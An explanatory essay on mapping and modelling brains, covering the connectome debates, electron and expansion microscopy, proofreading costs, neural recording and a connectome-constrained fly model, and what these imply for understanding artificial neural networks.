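# Can the human brain be mapped and modelled, and what does the answer imply for understanding artificial neural networks?

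## What it would mean to solve a brain or an artificial network

A nervous system is a network of cells that carries signals from the senses to the muscles and transforms them on the way. Connectomics is the branch of neuroscience that maps these networks. Its maps, called connectomes, show all the neurons in a nervous system, or in a stated part of it, and the synapses between them. Computational neuroscientists use connectomes to build computer models of brains. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI systems, get their name and a little of their arithmetic from the brain. Their developers have a record of every connection from the start but still cannot explain most of what the networks do. Researchers in both fields therefore face the question of how much a complete description of a network helps explain how it works.

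### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along an axon, a fibre that can branch many times and run a long way through the body. Where an axon meets another cell, it can form a synapse, a contact where the neuron releases a chemical that acts on that cell. The axon's signal is usually a spike, a pulse of voltage lasting about a millisecond. A neuron fires a spike when its combined input pushes the voltage across its membrane past a threshold. Some neurons, including some in the retina and in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, never spike and instead signal with smoothly varying voltages.

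An excitatory synapse makes the receiving cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. Some synapses are much stronger than others, and their strength changes with experience, which is essential for learning and memory. Neuromodulators, chemicals that linger in the fluid around the cells, can alter how neurons respond to one another. *The Connectome Debate*, a 2012 Scientific American article, puts the worm's nervous system at 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the human brain at around 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

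### Units, weights and training

The corresponding part of an artificial network is a unit, which amounts to one line of arithmetic:

y = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers and w is a list of weights, one for each input. The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the products. The bias b is one more number, and f is a fixed, simple function, very often one that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result y is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to other units. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

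If a unit has inputs x = (1, 0.5, 2), weights w = (0.8, −1, 0.3) and bias b = −0.4, the sum is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.5. Since this is positive, f returns it unchanged and the activation is 0.5. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the sum falls to −0.5, so f returns 0. A negative weight works, very roughly, like an inhibitory synapse.

Training sets the weights, usually by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input it multiplies. Suppose the right answer for the original inputs was 1, so the unit's output was 0.5 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.85, −0.975, 0.4) and the bias becomes −0.35, and the same inputs now give 0.8125. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, goes through a version of this trillions of times, with the next word of a text as the right answer. Its developers start with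 random values for billions or even trillions of parameters and leave the adjustments to an algorithm. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares their role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. For instance, the activations of two units give a point on a plane. If French text always moves that point up and to the right, that diagonal direction represents French, even though neither unit does so alone. A circuit is a set of connected parts in a brain or artificial network that together carry out one function. One circuit in the worm makes it wriggle backwards after a touch on the head and forwards after a touch on the tail. In the 1980s, the biologist Martin Chalfie used the wiring map and earlier findings to predict which cells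 drove each movement. He then destroyed those cells with a laser, and the results confirmed his predictions.

### Three senses of "solved"

Someone who claims to have solved a brain or a network may have a complete map of its parts and connections, a model that predicts its behaviour, or an explanation that a person can follow. They could have the map without the model, or the model without the explanation.

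Suppose an engineer opens up a machine that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. The engineer draws every component and wire, which gives a map but not a predictive model. The next move can't be worked out from the drawing because it doesn't show how much voltage each component needs before it switches. The engineer then measures the components and builds a software copy that correctly predicts the machine's move in every position. Asked why the machine took the corner, the engineer can still only list voltages. An explanation would be shorter than that list. Lillicrap and Kording point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that three rules are enough for unbeatable play, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. But the rules explain this machine only if its parts carry them out, since a machine that looked up each position in a stored table could play the same moves.

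Both gaps occur in practice. Biologists published the worm's map in 1986, but models of neuronal activity built on it bore little resemblance to the activity measured in living worms, according to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*. A language model doesn't have the first gap, because its parameters and the code that uses them are already a program that runs. It still has the second, because researchers can read every parameter and activation without having an explanation of how the model works. Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of someone's brain with an electrode on each neuron.

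The three also need not be achieved in a fixed order. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes how the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley modelled part of the fruit fly's visual system before a fly connectome existed, using recordings of neurons and the behaviour of courting flies that lacked particular cells. The connectome later confirmed some of the model's predictions.

Neuroscientists disagree about how much a predictive model is worth without an explanation. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, imagined a circuit model detailed down to the ion channels, the pores that let electric charge through a neuron's membrane. They argued that if running this model were the only way to predict behaviour, nobody should claim to understand how the behaviour arises. By their standard, which they took from the physicist Richard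 Feynman, people understand a theory when they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. In neuroscience, that would mean a hierarchy of simpler models, each of which predicts some important aspect of behaviour and shows which biological details matter for it. Gao and Ganguli used artificial networks to imagine complete experimental success, because researchers already know these networks' connections, activity, learning rule and whole training history. They found that researchers still lacked a meaningful understanding of them.

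Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a short explanation has to exist. Nobody has managed to reduce strong play at Go to a few rules. There are about 10^1600 plausible games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each, and any small set of rules leaves out a great deal of useful information. Recognising everyday objects may be even harder to reduce to rules, because it depends on knowing many particular facts about the world. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and these facts don't follow from any general principle. In the work they cite, networks that sort photographs into categories could not readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters, and even the shrunken versions were unreadable. By contrast, the code that defines and trains such a network fits on a few screens. They conclude that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns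 before trying to work out what it has learned.

A standard reply from physics is that temperature and pressure describe a gas very well even though nobody can follow every atom, so the brain may have similar summary quantities. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each neuron may be unique and carry a history that goes back to the animal's birth. This is a good argument against a single short description that could replace a whole brain, but a weaker one against the set of partial descriptions that Gao and Ganguli ask for. Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that good models are within reach for simple tasks, such as the reflex that keeps the eyes steady while the head turns.

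### The 2012 debate over wiring maps

On 2 April 2012, Sebastian Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Movshon of New York University debated at Columbia University whether a map of a brain's wiring, or connectome, would reveal how the brain computes. *The Great Brain Debate* (2012), National Geographic's announcement of the event, gave the sceptics' argument that a genome is a blueprint that explains little about how an organism works, and that a connectome would explain no more about how a brain works.

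According to Hutton's *Brain Brawl*, Seung thought neuroscientists had become short-sighted because the need for the next paper and the next grant tied each of them to a small part of the system. A map of every connection, called a connectome, might let them see the physical traces of memories and the faulty wiring that Seung suspected behind schizophrenia and autism. Movshon did not object to gathering data but thought this was the wrong kind. A connectome records the connections between individual cells in one animal, but answering the large questions requires finding patterns of wiring and activity that hold across many brains. Movshon also thought that knowing the brain's physical structure would not necessarily reveal the computation it carries out. For example, memories might depend on molecular switches inside neurons and synapses, which a map of connections would miss.

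The worm was Movshon's best evidence. Its wiring map had been available for a quarter of a century, and Scientific American quotes him as saying that it "by itself has not explained anything". Seung replied that the worm was a special case because its neurons are hard to record from. According to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012), a blog post by a viewer, the moderator Carl Zimmer immediately saw that this reply was weak, because if wiring reveals function, the difficulty of recording should not matter. But the qualifier "by itself" is important, because researchers do use the map to guide experiments. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for more than two decades and was in the audience, told Scientific American that her laboratory consulted the wiring diagrams for every experiment and drew its hypotheses from them. Chalfie's touch circuit was worked out in the same way.

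Movshon argued the case again in 2016, against Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute. He drew a comparison with Beethoven's music, which nobody explains by the exact vibration of every string (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Watch the Great Debate on Connectomics*, 2016). Helmstaedter asked how Movshon could know in advance which level of detail was right, and proposed measuring first to find out.

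Seung later tested his own side of the argument. Until then, researchers had mostly used connectomes to explain functions that physiologists had already found with electrodes or microscopes. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) studied three types of cell in the fruit fly's visual system, together called Dm3, whose responses nobody had reported recording. For each Dm3 cell, he plotted the positions of the cells that supply its strongest input. These input cells match the facets of the fly's eye one to one. The plots were narrow ellipses, about four times as long as they were wide, and each type's ellipses lined up with a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. Seung therefore predicted that each type responds best to edges at its own angle. Kyllmann and Keesey report in *Connectomes* (2026), a review of the field, that recordings from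 living flies have since confirmed this prediction.

That is a success for Seung's view, though the prediction relied on more than a wiring map. It also used earlier recordings, which showed that each input cell responds to about one facet's share of the visual field, and assumed that a Dm3 cell simply adds up its inputs. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, recorded from 43 types of visual cell in the fly and compared the results with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for preferred angle but surprisingly poor for the size of the area to which a cell responds. Wiring plainly constrains what a circuit can do, more than Movshon's remarks about the worm would suggest, but physiologists still have to record from cells to learn what can't be predicted from the wiring.

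### Two definitions of understanding

Researchers in both fields have since tried to define understanding in testable terms. In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Harvard neurobiologist Jeff Lichtman propose three benchmarks for understanding a neural circuit.

1. Given a connectome and the relevant physiological quantities, simulate the activity that would arise under diverse conditions.
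2. Predict what changes if someone silences particular neurons, cuts connections or alters the strength of synapses.
3. Generate artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones.

None of the three includes a human reader. Jain and Lichtman argue that evolution has left so many tweaks and makeshift solutions in nervous systems that people will struggle to produce a simple model through manual analysis. They look to AI to build predictive models instead.

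The leading definition of what it means to understand an artificial network comes from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers. Interpretability researchers study a trained network's parameters and activations to learn how it produces its outputs. In mechanistic interpretability, they look for the mechanisms that let the network handle cases that were not in its training data. The review defines understanding as being able to use knowledge of these mechanisms to predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network or designing a better one. Researchers work towards this by breaking the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

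Artificial networks easily meet the brain benchmarks of Jain and Lichtman. Anyone with a network's file can simulate its activity exactly by running it, learn the effect of silencing a unit by setting its activation to zero and running the file again, and produce more networks of the same kind by training afresh from new random values. Taken literally, the benchmarks would therefore count every language model as already understood, which nobody in the field believes. They suit brains, where a working simulation would be a great achievement in itself. Sharkey and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that the prediction come from knowledge of the mechanism, but their "or" lets practical success suffice instead. An engineer can sometimes change a network's behaviour by editing one part of it even though the relevant knowledge also sits elsewhere, so practical success can come with a mistaken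 account of the mechanism. The field still lacks agreed concepts that might settle such cases. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little consensus on a framework.

### Simulation and emulation

A model can also produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail.

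Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, which makes it a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would contain the trace of that memory, if there was one, and would otherwise report that it had none. More training on the same diary would not remove this difference, because the diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain.

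What counts as an emulation depends on the phrase "at a chosen level of detail". Nobody yet knows whether a faithful emulation of the brain could stop at neurons and synapses or would also need individual molecules, hormones and non-neuronal cells. Movshon and Helmstaedter's dispute is another form of this question. Zanichelli and colleagues also define emulation separately from faithfulness, so a model can have the right kind of internal structure to count as an emulation and still predict badly. Emulating an artificial network is trivial, since a copy of the file performs the same operations for the same reasons, but the copy explains nothing new. A smaller network trained only to imitate a larger one's answers would be a simulation.

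### Why look inside AI systems

AI developers design the training process, and training produces the system's abilities. Sharkey and colleagues write that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms behind those abilities. People who want to understand them hope to monitor a system for signs of dangerous reasoning, correct its behaviour by editing its parameters, and predict what it will do in situations that no test has covered. Some also hope to learn from the networks. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human-designed tool presumably represents something about proteins that biologists do not know.

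Tests of behaviour alone can't show which of several possible causes produced an output. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model could score very well on a collection of anglers' photographs, but the score wouldn't show how the model might do with a fish in open water.

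## How a brain is mapped and recorded, and how far this has got

An engineer can get the complete map of an artificial network by copying a file, but neuroscientists have to assemble a brain's map from microscope images of dead tissue. So far they have mapped whole brains only in small invertebrates such as worms and flies. The main obstacle to mapping larger brains is that software still makes mistakes when it follows a neuron from image to image, and people have to find and correct those mistakes.

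### From tissue to wiring map

To map an animal's brain, researchers first kill the animal and pump chemicals through its brain to fix the tissue, or stabilise its structure. They then remove the brain and stain it, typically with osmium, a heavy metal that makes cell membranes stand out. Fixed tissue no longer changes, so imaging can take years, but any piece torn or lost leaves a gap in the fibres that ran through it.

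An ordinary light microscope can't separate points closer together than about 250 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the thinnest axons are around 50 nanometres across, and the gap between the two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. Mapping teams therefore use electron microscopes and aim for voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres along each side.

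Jain and Lichtman describe two ways of slicing the tissue. Some teams first cut the whole sample into sections about a thousandth as thick as a hair. They collect the sections on flexible tape and image them one after another. Other teams scan the top face of an uncut block, shave off a thin layer and scan the face below. A beam of ions can shave off as little as 5 nanometres at a time, which makes it easier to follow fibres that run up and down through the block. However, shaving destroys each layer, so teams cannot image it again.

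Both methods are slow. The most advanced microscopes scan with 91 electron beams at once and capture up to about 200 million voxels a second, allowing for downtime. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 million billion voxels if each voxel is 10 nanometres wide. Twenty of these microscopes would need to run day and night for four years to image one.

Software then has to align the images. A small shift between neighbouring slices can make a thin axon seem to stop, or to continue into the axon next to it. Zanichelli and colleagues name misalignment as a dominant cause of later tracing errors. The best recent methods leave as few as 0.06% of image pairs misaligned.

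Next, an artificial neural network traces the cells. Google's flood-filling networks start from a single pixel and find all the others that belong to the same object (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). This produces a three-dimensional shape for every cell, but the tracing contains two kinds of mistake. A split error breaks one neuron into pieces, and the map loses the synapses on the detached piece. A merge error joins two neurons, which adds connections that don't exist.

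Even rare mistakes do a lot of damage because axons are so long. An axon that runs for one millimetre through slices 20 nanometres thick appears in 50,000 images. Suppose the software loses its way only once in every 50,000 images, and at random. The chance of following the axon from end to end is then

(1 − 1/50,000)^50,000 ≈ 0.37

so almost two-thirds of such axons would contain an error. To get 99% of them right, the software could afford only one mistake in about five million images.

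Another network, trained on examples that people have labelled, finds the synapses using visual signs such as the tiny sacs of transmitter chemical on the sending side. Combining the synapses with the cell shapes gives the wiring map, a list of which neuron contacts which, and at how many places. A missed synapse removes one contact from this list. A merge error is worse, because it assigns every synapse on a branch to the wrong cell.

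Finally, human proofreaders correct the shapes by cutting false joins and reattaching loose pieces. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more because it is much bigger and has more branches. At 20 to 30 minutes each, the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fly's brain would take one person 23 to 35 years of full-time work, which fits the "tens of person-years" given in *Probe-EM* (2026). E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit research organisation that develops mapping methods, puts proofreading at more than 95% of a project's total cost.

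### Reducing the human work

Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is meant to automate most of the proofreading. It first generates many ways to join the fragments of a neuron. A separate network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then uses a larger stretch of tissue to score how closely each candidate resembles a real neuron in branching, curvature and proportions. Human reviewers used to catch most of the implausible joins that this step now rejects. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold gain in proofreading speed on high-quality image data, but note that other groups still have to confirm it on other kinds of data.

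Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, also trained a system on past corrections, using those that proofreaders had made to the map of a male fly. They estimate that it could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at a fifth of the cost. In a second test, it automatically attached 200,000 loose fragments, which would have taken a person four years. This raised the share of connections captured in the map by only 1.3 percentage points, probably because most of the remaining fragments were small and had few synapses.

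Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, enlarges the tissue itself. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls it apart evenly in all directions. At twentyfold expansion, a 50-nanometre axon becomes 1,000 nanometres wide, four times the resolution limit of a light microscope. A laboratory can then trace neurons without an electron microscope, which costs between half a million and ten million dollars. The laboratory can also use coloured labels on particular proteins to distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to find gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells that electron microscopy tends to miss.

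In 2025 a group used this approach, which they called LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex and hippocampus about as accurately as the best electron-microscope methods. The group still needed human proofreaders. Their microscope took 6.5 hours to cover a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so a full cubic millimetre would take about nine months. Faster light microscopes exist, and the way the tissue is prepared does not rule them out.

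Protein barcodes could make perfect tracing unnecessary. Researchers use viruses to give each neuron a random combination of marker proteins, then read the combination by staining the expanded tissue in several rounds. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice carry the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell. With 25 markers, each either present or absent, there are 2^25 or about 34 million combinations, so about 2,400 neurons in a human brain would share each one. These neurons can usually be told apart by position, unless they touch. If a neuron has 4,000 partners, the chance that one of them shares its code is about 4,000 in 34 million, or 0.012%. That would affect roughly 10 million neurons in the whole brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues think compares well with current electron-microscope error rates. Delivery is a bigger obstacle for now, because viruses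 injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells. The far end of an axon may also show a slightly different code from the cell body.

### The maps so far

| Nervous system | Published | Neurons | State of the map | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | Complete | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | about 140,000 | Complete | Zanichelli and colleagues |
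| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 | Complete | Januszewski and Jain |
| Larval zebrafish, brain | preliminary data | at least 70,000 | Proofreading under way | Schons; Januszewski and Jain |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons proofread by 2025 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human, 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 cells | 104 cells proofread at release | Zanichelli and colleagues |

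John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues traced the worm's nervous system by hand over about a decade, combining images from several animals. In 2021, researchers finished mapping eight more worms, which took two years with automated imaging and better software. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the female fly's brain.

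The male fly's map appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026, after a ten-year collaboration between Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia. It contains 125 million synaptic connections and has more neurons than any earlier finished map. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as the first finished map of a male fly's whole central nervous system. It covers the brain and the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes or antennae to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare it with female maps to find wiring that differs between the sexes, and to get a first idea of how much the rest of the wiring varies between two individuals.

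The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project, whose software detected 523 million synapses in a piece of cortex the size of a grain of sand. Cortex looks like a tangle under the microscope, and it was unclear how selectively its neurons connect. The New York Times (2025) reported that the MICrONS team found distinct kinds of inhibitory neuron that connect only to certain other types. Mariela Petkova, a Harvard biophysicist outside the project, told the newspaper that the brain "is a lot less messy than people thought".

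This wiring rule is evidence against an assumption that some modellers made when they had no map, that neurons connect wherever their branches pass close enough together. It also gives some hope that people can describe cortex without listing every synapse. But the rule comes from one region of one mouse, and nobody knows how many such rules there are.

The human sample is a thin slab of cortex removed during epilepsy surgery. Software found about 150 million synapses in it. Researchers saw knotted axons and pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than expected. Because people have checked so few of its cells, the sample is better suited to finding surprising structures than to mapping a circuit.

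### What a mouse or a human brain would cost

The images of the human sample take up 1.4 petabytes, and a petabyte is a million gigabytes. A whole human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so imaging all of it in the same way would produce

1.4 petabytes × 1.2 million ≈ 1.7 million petabytes, or 1.7 zettabytes

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming 10-nanometre voxels and two bytes per voxel. They cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage in the world in 2025, so the images would fill more than a tenth of it. Current compression methods shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. At that ratio, 1.7 zettabytes would become about 13,000 petabytes, which a few of the largest data centres could hold.

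Labour is harder to reduce. Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 each, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. Even that is too low at present, because Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Estimates like this usually refer to large pyramidal cells, which are among the hardest to trace, so the average neuron should cost less. To map a whole brain for about $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

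The standard estimate for mapping a mouse brain comes from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, the British health-research foundation. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion, and the project could take up to 17 years. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* rounds the projection to $10 billion and about 15 years.

Schons, a physician who led the *State of Brain Emulation* project, now thinks mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and $100 million. He bases this on expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. In the same essay, he also estimates that the first mouse map would cost in the "low hundreds of millions", assuming software takes over nearly all the proofreading.

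The higher of his two figures is easier to defend. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading cost by PATHFINDER's factor of 84 leaves $83–250 million, and adding Wellcome's imaging cost brings the total to roughly $280–550 million. To reach $100 million, researchers would also have to replace electron microscopes with cheaper light microscopes across an entire mouse brain, which nobody has yet done. PATHFINDER's gain would also have to hold in every region of the brain. Still, only one of the three advances has to work as reported for the cost to fall from billions to hundreds of millions.

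Public funders are moving more cautiously. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme called BRAIN CONNECTS, which aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. In 2024 Wellcome awarded a grant to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where the first worm was mapped, to work up from small vertebrates towards the mouse. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave $19 million to Bock, now at the University of Vermont (Flavin, 2026, *UVM receives $19M grant to build a national neuroscience observatory*). He wants to image many smaller samples instead of making another giant map, so that researchers without access to the equipment can compare one brain with another.

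For a human brain, Schons simply multiplies the mouse figures by a thousand to get about $100 billion for the first map and tens of billions for each later one. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), his team extends the historical trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, mapping the brain's 86 billion neurons would cost about $86 billion. Schons also guesses that a first human emulation, which would need such a map, might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, though he allows for it costing ten times as much and arriving 20 to 50 years later. His guess of tens of billions implies that he expects mapping to become cheaper still.

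### Recording a living brain

Modellers also need to know when neurons fire. They use recordings to set the physiological quantities that a wiring map leaves out and to check whether a finished model behaves like the animal. Recording requires a living brain, while mapping destroys the brain and captures its wiring at a single moment. Researchers who want both from one animal therefore have to record first, and they can't run any further experiments on it after mapping.

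A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish while it performed behavioural tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. They could record the neurons through a microscope because the larva is small and transparent. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019. In 2026, Google released a preliminary dataset that combines both kinds of data.

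Electrodes give the most precise timing, detecting individual spikes to the millisecond. But they usually record from only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons at once, and inserting them damages brain tissue.

To record more cells, researchers use calcium imaging. They genetically alter an animal's neurons to produce a protein that lights up when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike. They have recorded up to a million neurons in mouse cortex this way. But the light changes much more slowly than the spikes. One common version of the protein takes 60 milliseconds to reach half its brightness and another 150 to lose half of it, so several spikes in quick succession merge into one glow. The microscope adds further delay, since it often scans a volume of brain only 1 to 30 times a second.

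Voltage imaging uses molecules that respond directly to the voltage across the membrane, and it can show single spikes. Its signals are faint, since a change of 100 millivolts alters the brightness by only 2 to 50%, while calcium signals can involve changes of more than 1,000%. Researchers must compensate with strong light, which injures the cells and typically limits a session to minutes. They have still come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish fast enough to capture spikes.

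No method has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the larval zebrafish brain and about half of the worm's neurons, and both miss most of the fast timing. The worm is hard to record despite its small size because it moves. Its head can swing nearly twice its own width in a second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow, so researchers capture less than a third of its neurons when it crawls freely. Seung's 2012 reply to Movshon, that worm neurons are hard to record from, still holds.

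Mammalian brain tissue scatters light, so even the best microscopes can't pick out single cells deeper than about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would also produce 14 billion measurements a second for a mouse and 17 trillion for a human. Schons puts current optical recording at a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second, which is too few by a factor of 700 for the mouse and 860,000 for the human. Because researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue but must record a living brain in real time, Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to arrive long before matching recordings. Modellers would then have to infer much of the activity from structure and molecules.

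Recordings of single neurons in people come almost entirely from patients who need brain surgery or take part in trials of implants. In one study, researchers recorded 596 neurons across eight patients, at most about 100 at a time, in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes. Scanners outside the head can cover the whole brain but cannot record individual neurons. Functional MRI, for instance, measures changes in blood flow that reflect the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

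The largest human project announced in late 2026 relies on such scanners. Over five years, the Stanford Digital Brain Project plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people, using MRI and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Its scientists will train an AI model on the data and call the result a digital twin of the human brain. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) notes open questions about whether the twin is feasible and would be useful. With around 140 hours of data per person, the model may learn to predict large-scale activity well. It would be a simulation rather than an emulation of neural circuits, because the data do not resolve individual neurons or synapses.

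## From a wiring map to a running model

To simulate activity with a connectome, a programmer has to add a rule for what each neuron does with its input. The result is called a connectome-constrained model. Its connections come from a connectome, and its other quantities are assumed or fitted. Researchers have built several such models of the fruit fly's nervous system, and many of the models' predictions have held up in living flies. Researchers have also built much larger models of mouse and human brains, but nobody has a connectome of either brain, so they had to fill in the wiring by other means.

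### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

In the most widely used rule, input pushes a neuron's voltage up or down, the voltage leaks back towards a resting value, and the neuron fires a spike if the voltage reaches a threshold. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

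Here v is the voltage across the neuron's membrane and V_rest is its resting value, −52 millivolts (mV). The variable g is the input acting on the neuron, also in millivolts. A positive g pulls the voltage up and a negative g pulls it down. T, which is 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds, and τ, which is 5 milliseconds, sets how quickly the input fades. When v reaches −45 mV the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike reaches each target neuron 1.8 milliseconds after it occurs and changes that neuron's g by

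w = s × n × 0.275 mV

where n is the number of synapses between the two neurons and s is +1 for an excitatory neuron or −1 for an inhibitory one.

Suppose a resting neuron receives 200 synapses from an excitatory neuron and 100 from an inhibitory one. An excitatory spike adds 55 mV to g, and an inhibitory spike subtracts 27.5 mV. In each one-millisecond step, v changes by (g − (v + 52))/20 and g loses a fifth of its value. The table compares an excitatory spike alone with the same spike followed two milliseconds later by an inhibitory one.

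| Time (ms) | g, excitation only | v, excitation only | g, with inhibition | v, with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0 | −52.00 | 55.0 | −52.00 |
| 1 | 44.0 | −49.25 | 44.0 | −49.25 |
| 2 | 35.2 | −47.19 | 7.7 | −47.19 |
| 3 | 28.2 | −45.67 | 6.2 | −47.04 |
| 4 | spike | −44.58 | 4.9 | −46.98 |
| 5 | | | 3.9 | −46.99 |

Without inhibition, the voltage passes −45 mV at the fourth step and the neuron fires, but with inhibition it peaks about 2 mV below that level and starts to fall. Solving the equations exactly shows that one incoming spike can raise the voltage by at most 16% of the amount it adds to g. A single spike therefore has to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron alone. Most connections have far fewer, so a neuron usually fires only when several inputs arrive close together.

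Only some of these numbers come from the map:

| Quantity | Where Shiu and colleagues got it |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | The connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Software that predicts the transmitter from the microscope images |
| Resting voltage, threshold, delays and time constants | Earlier fly recordings and models, with one value for all neurons |
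| Effect of one synapse (0.275 mV) | Chosen to make one known response come out right |
| Activity without any input | Assumed to be zero |

The model also treats each neuron as a single point and omits several kinds of signal that the map does not show.

### Predicting how a fly feeds and grooms

Shiu and colleagues applied these equations to 127,400 neurons of the female fly's brain. In each virtual experiment they made chosen sensory neurons fire at a set rate, then counted the spikes in every other neuron over one simulated second. They started with feeding because the whole pathway, from taste neurons to the muscles of the proboscis (the fly's feeding tube), lies inside the mapped volume.

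When a hungry fly tastes sugar, a motor neuron called MN9 helps extend the proboscis. In the model, stimulating sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head made MN9 fire more on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. The strongest stimulation activated only 455 neurons. The team then stimulated and silenced the most active of these one at a time. They found 47 that responded to sugar and could trigger MN9, including 14 that each reduced MN9's firing by at least a fifth when silenced.

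The researchers tested the model in living flies using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. They switched on 106 cell types in the feeding region, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 of them would drive MN9, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, since only 14 types drove MN9. Its positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were right.

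Some predictions contradicted researchers' expectations. Scientists had suggested that a class of taste neuron called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9, though not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. Activating them in living flies likewise reduced feeding responses to weak sugar water but not to strong sugar water.

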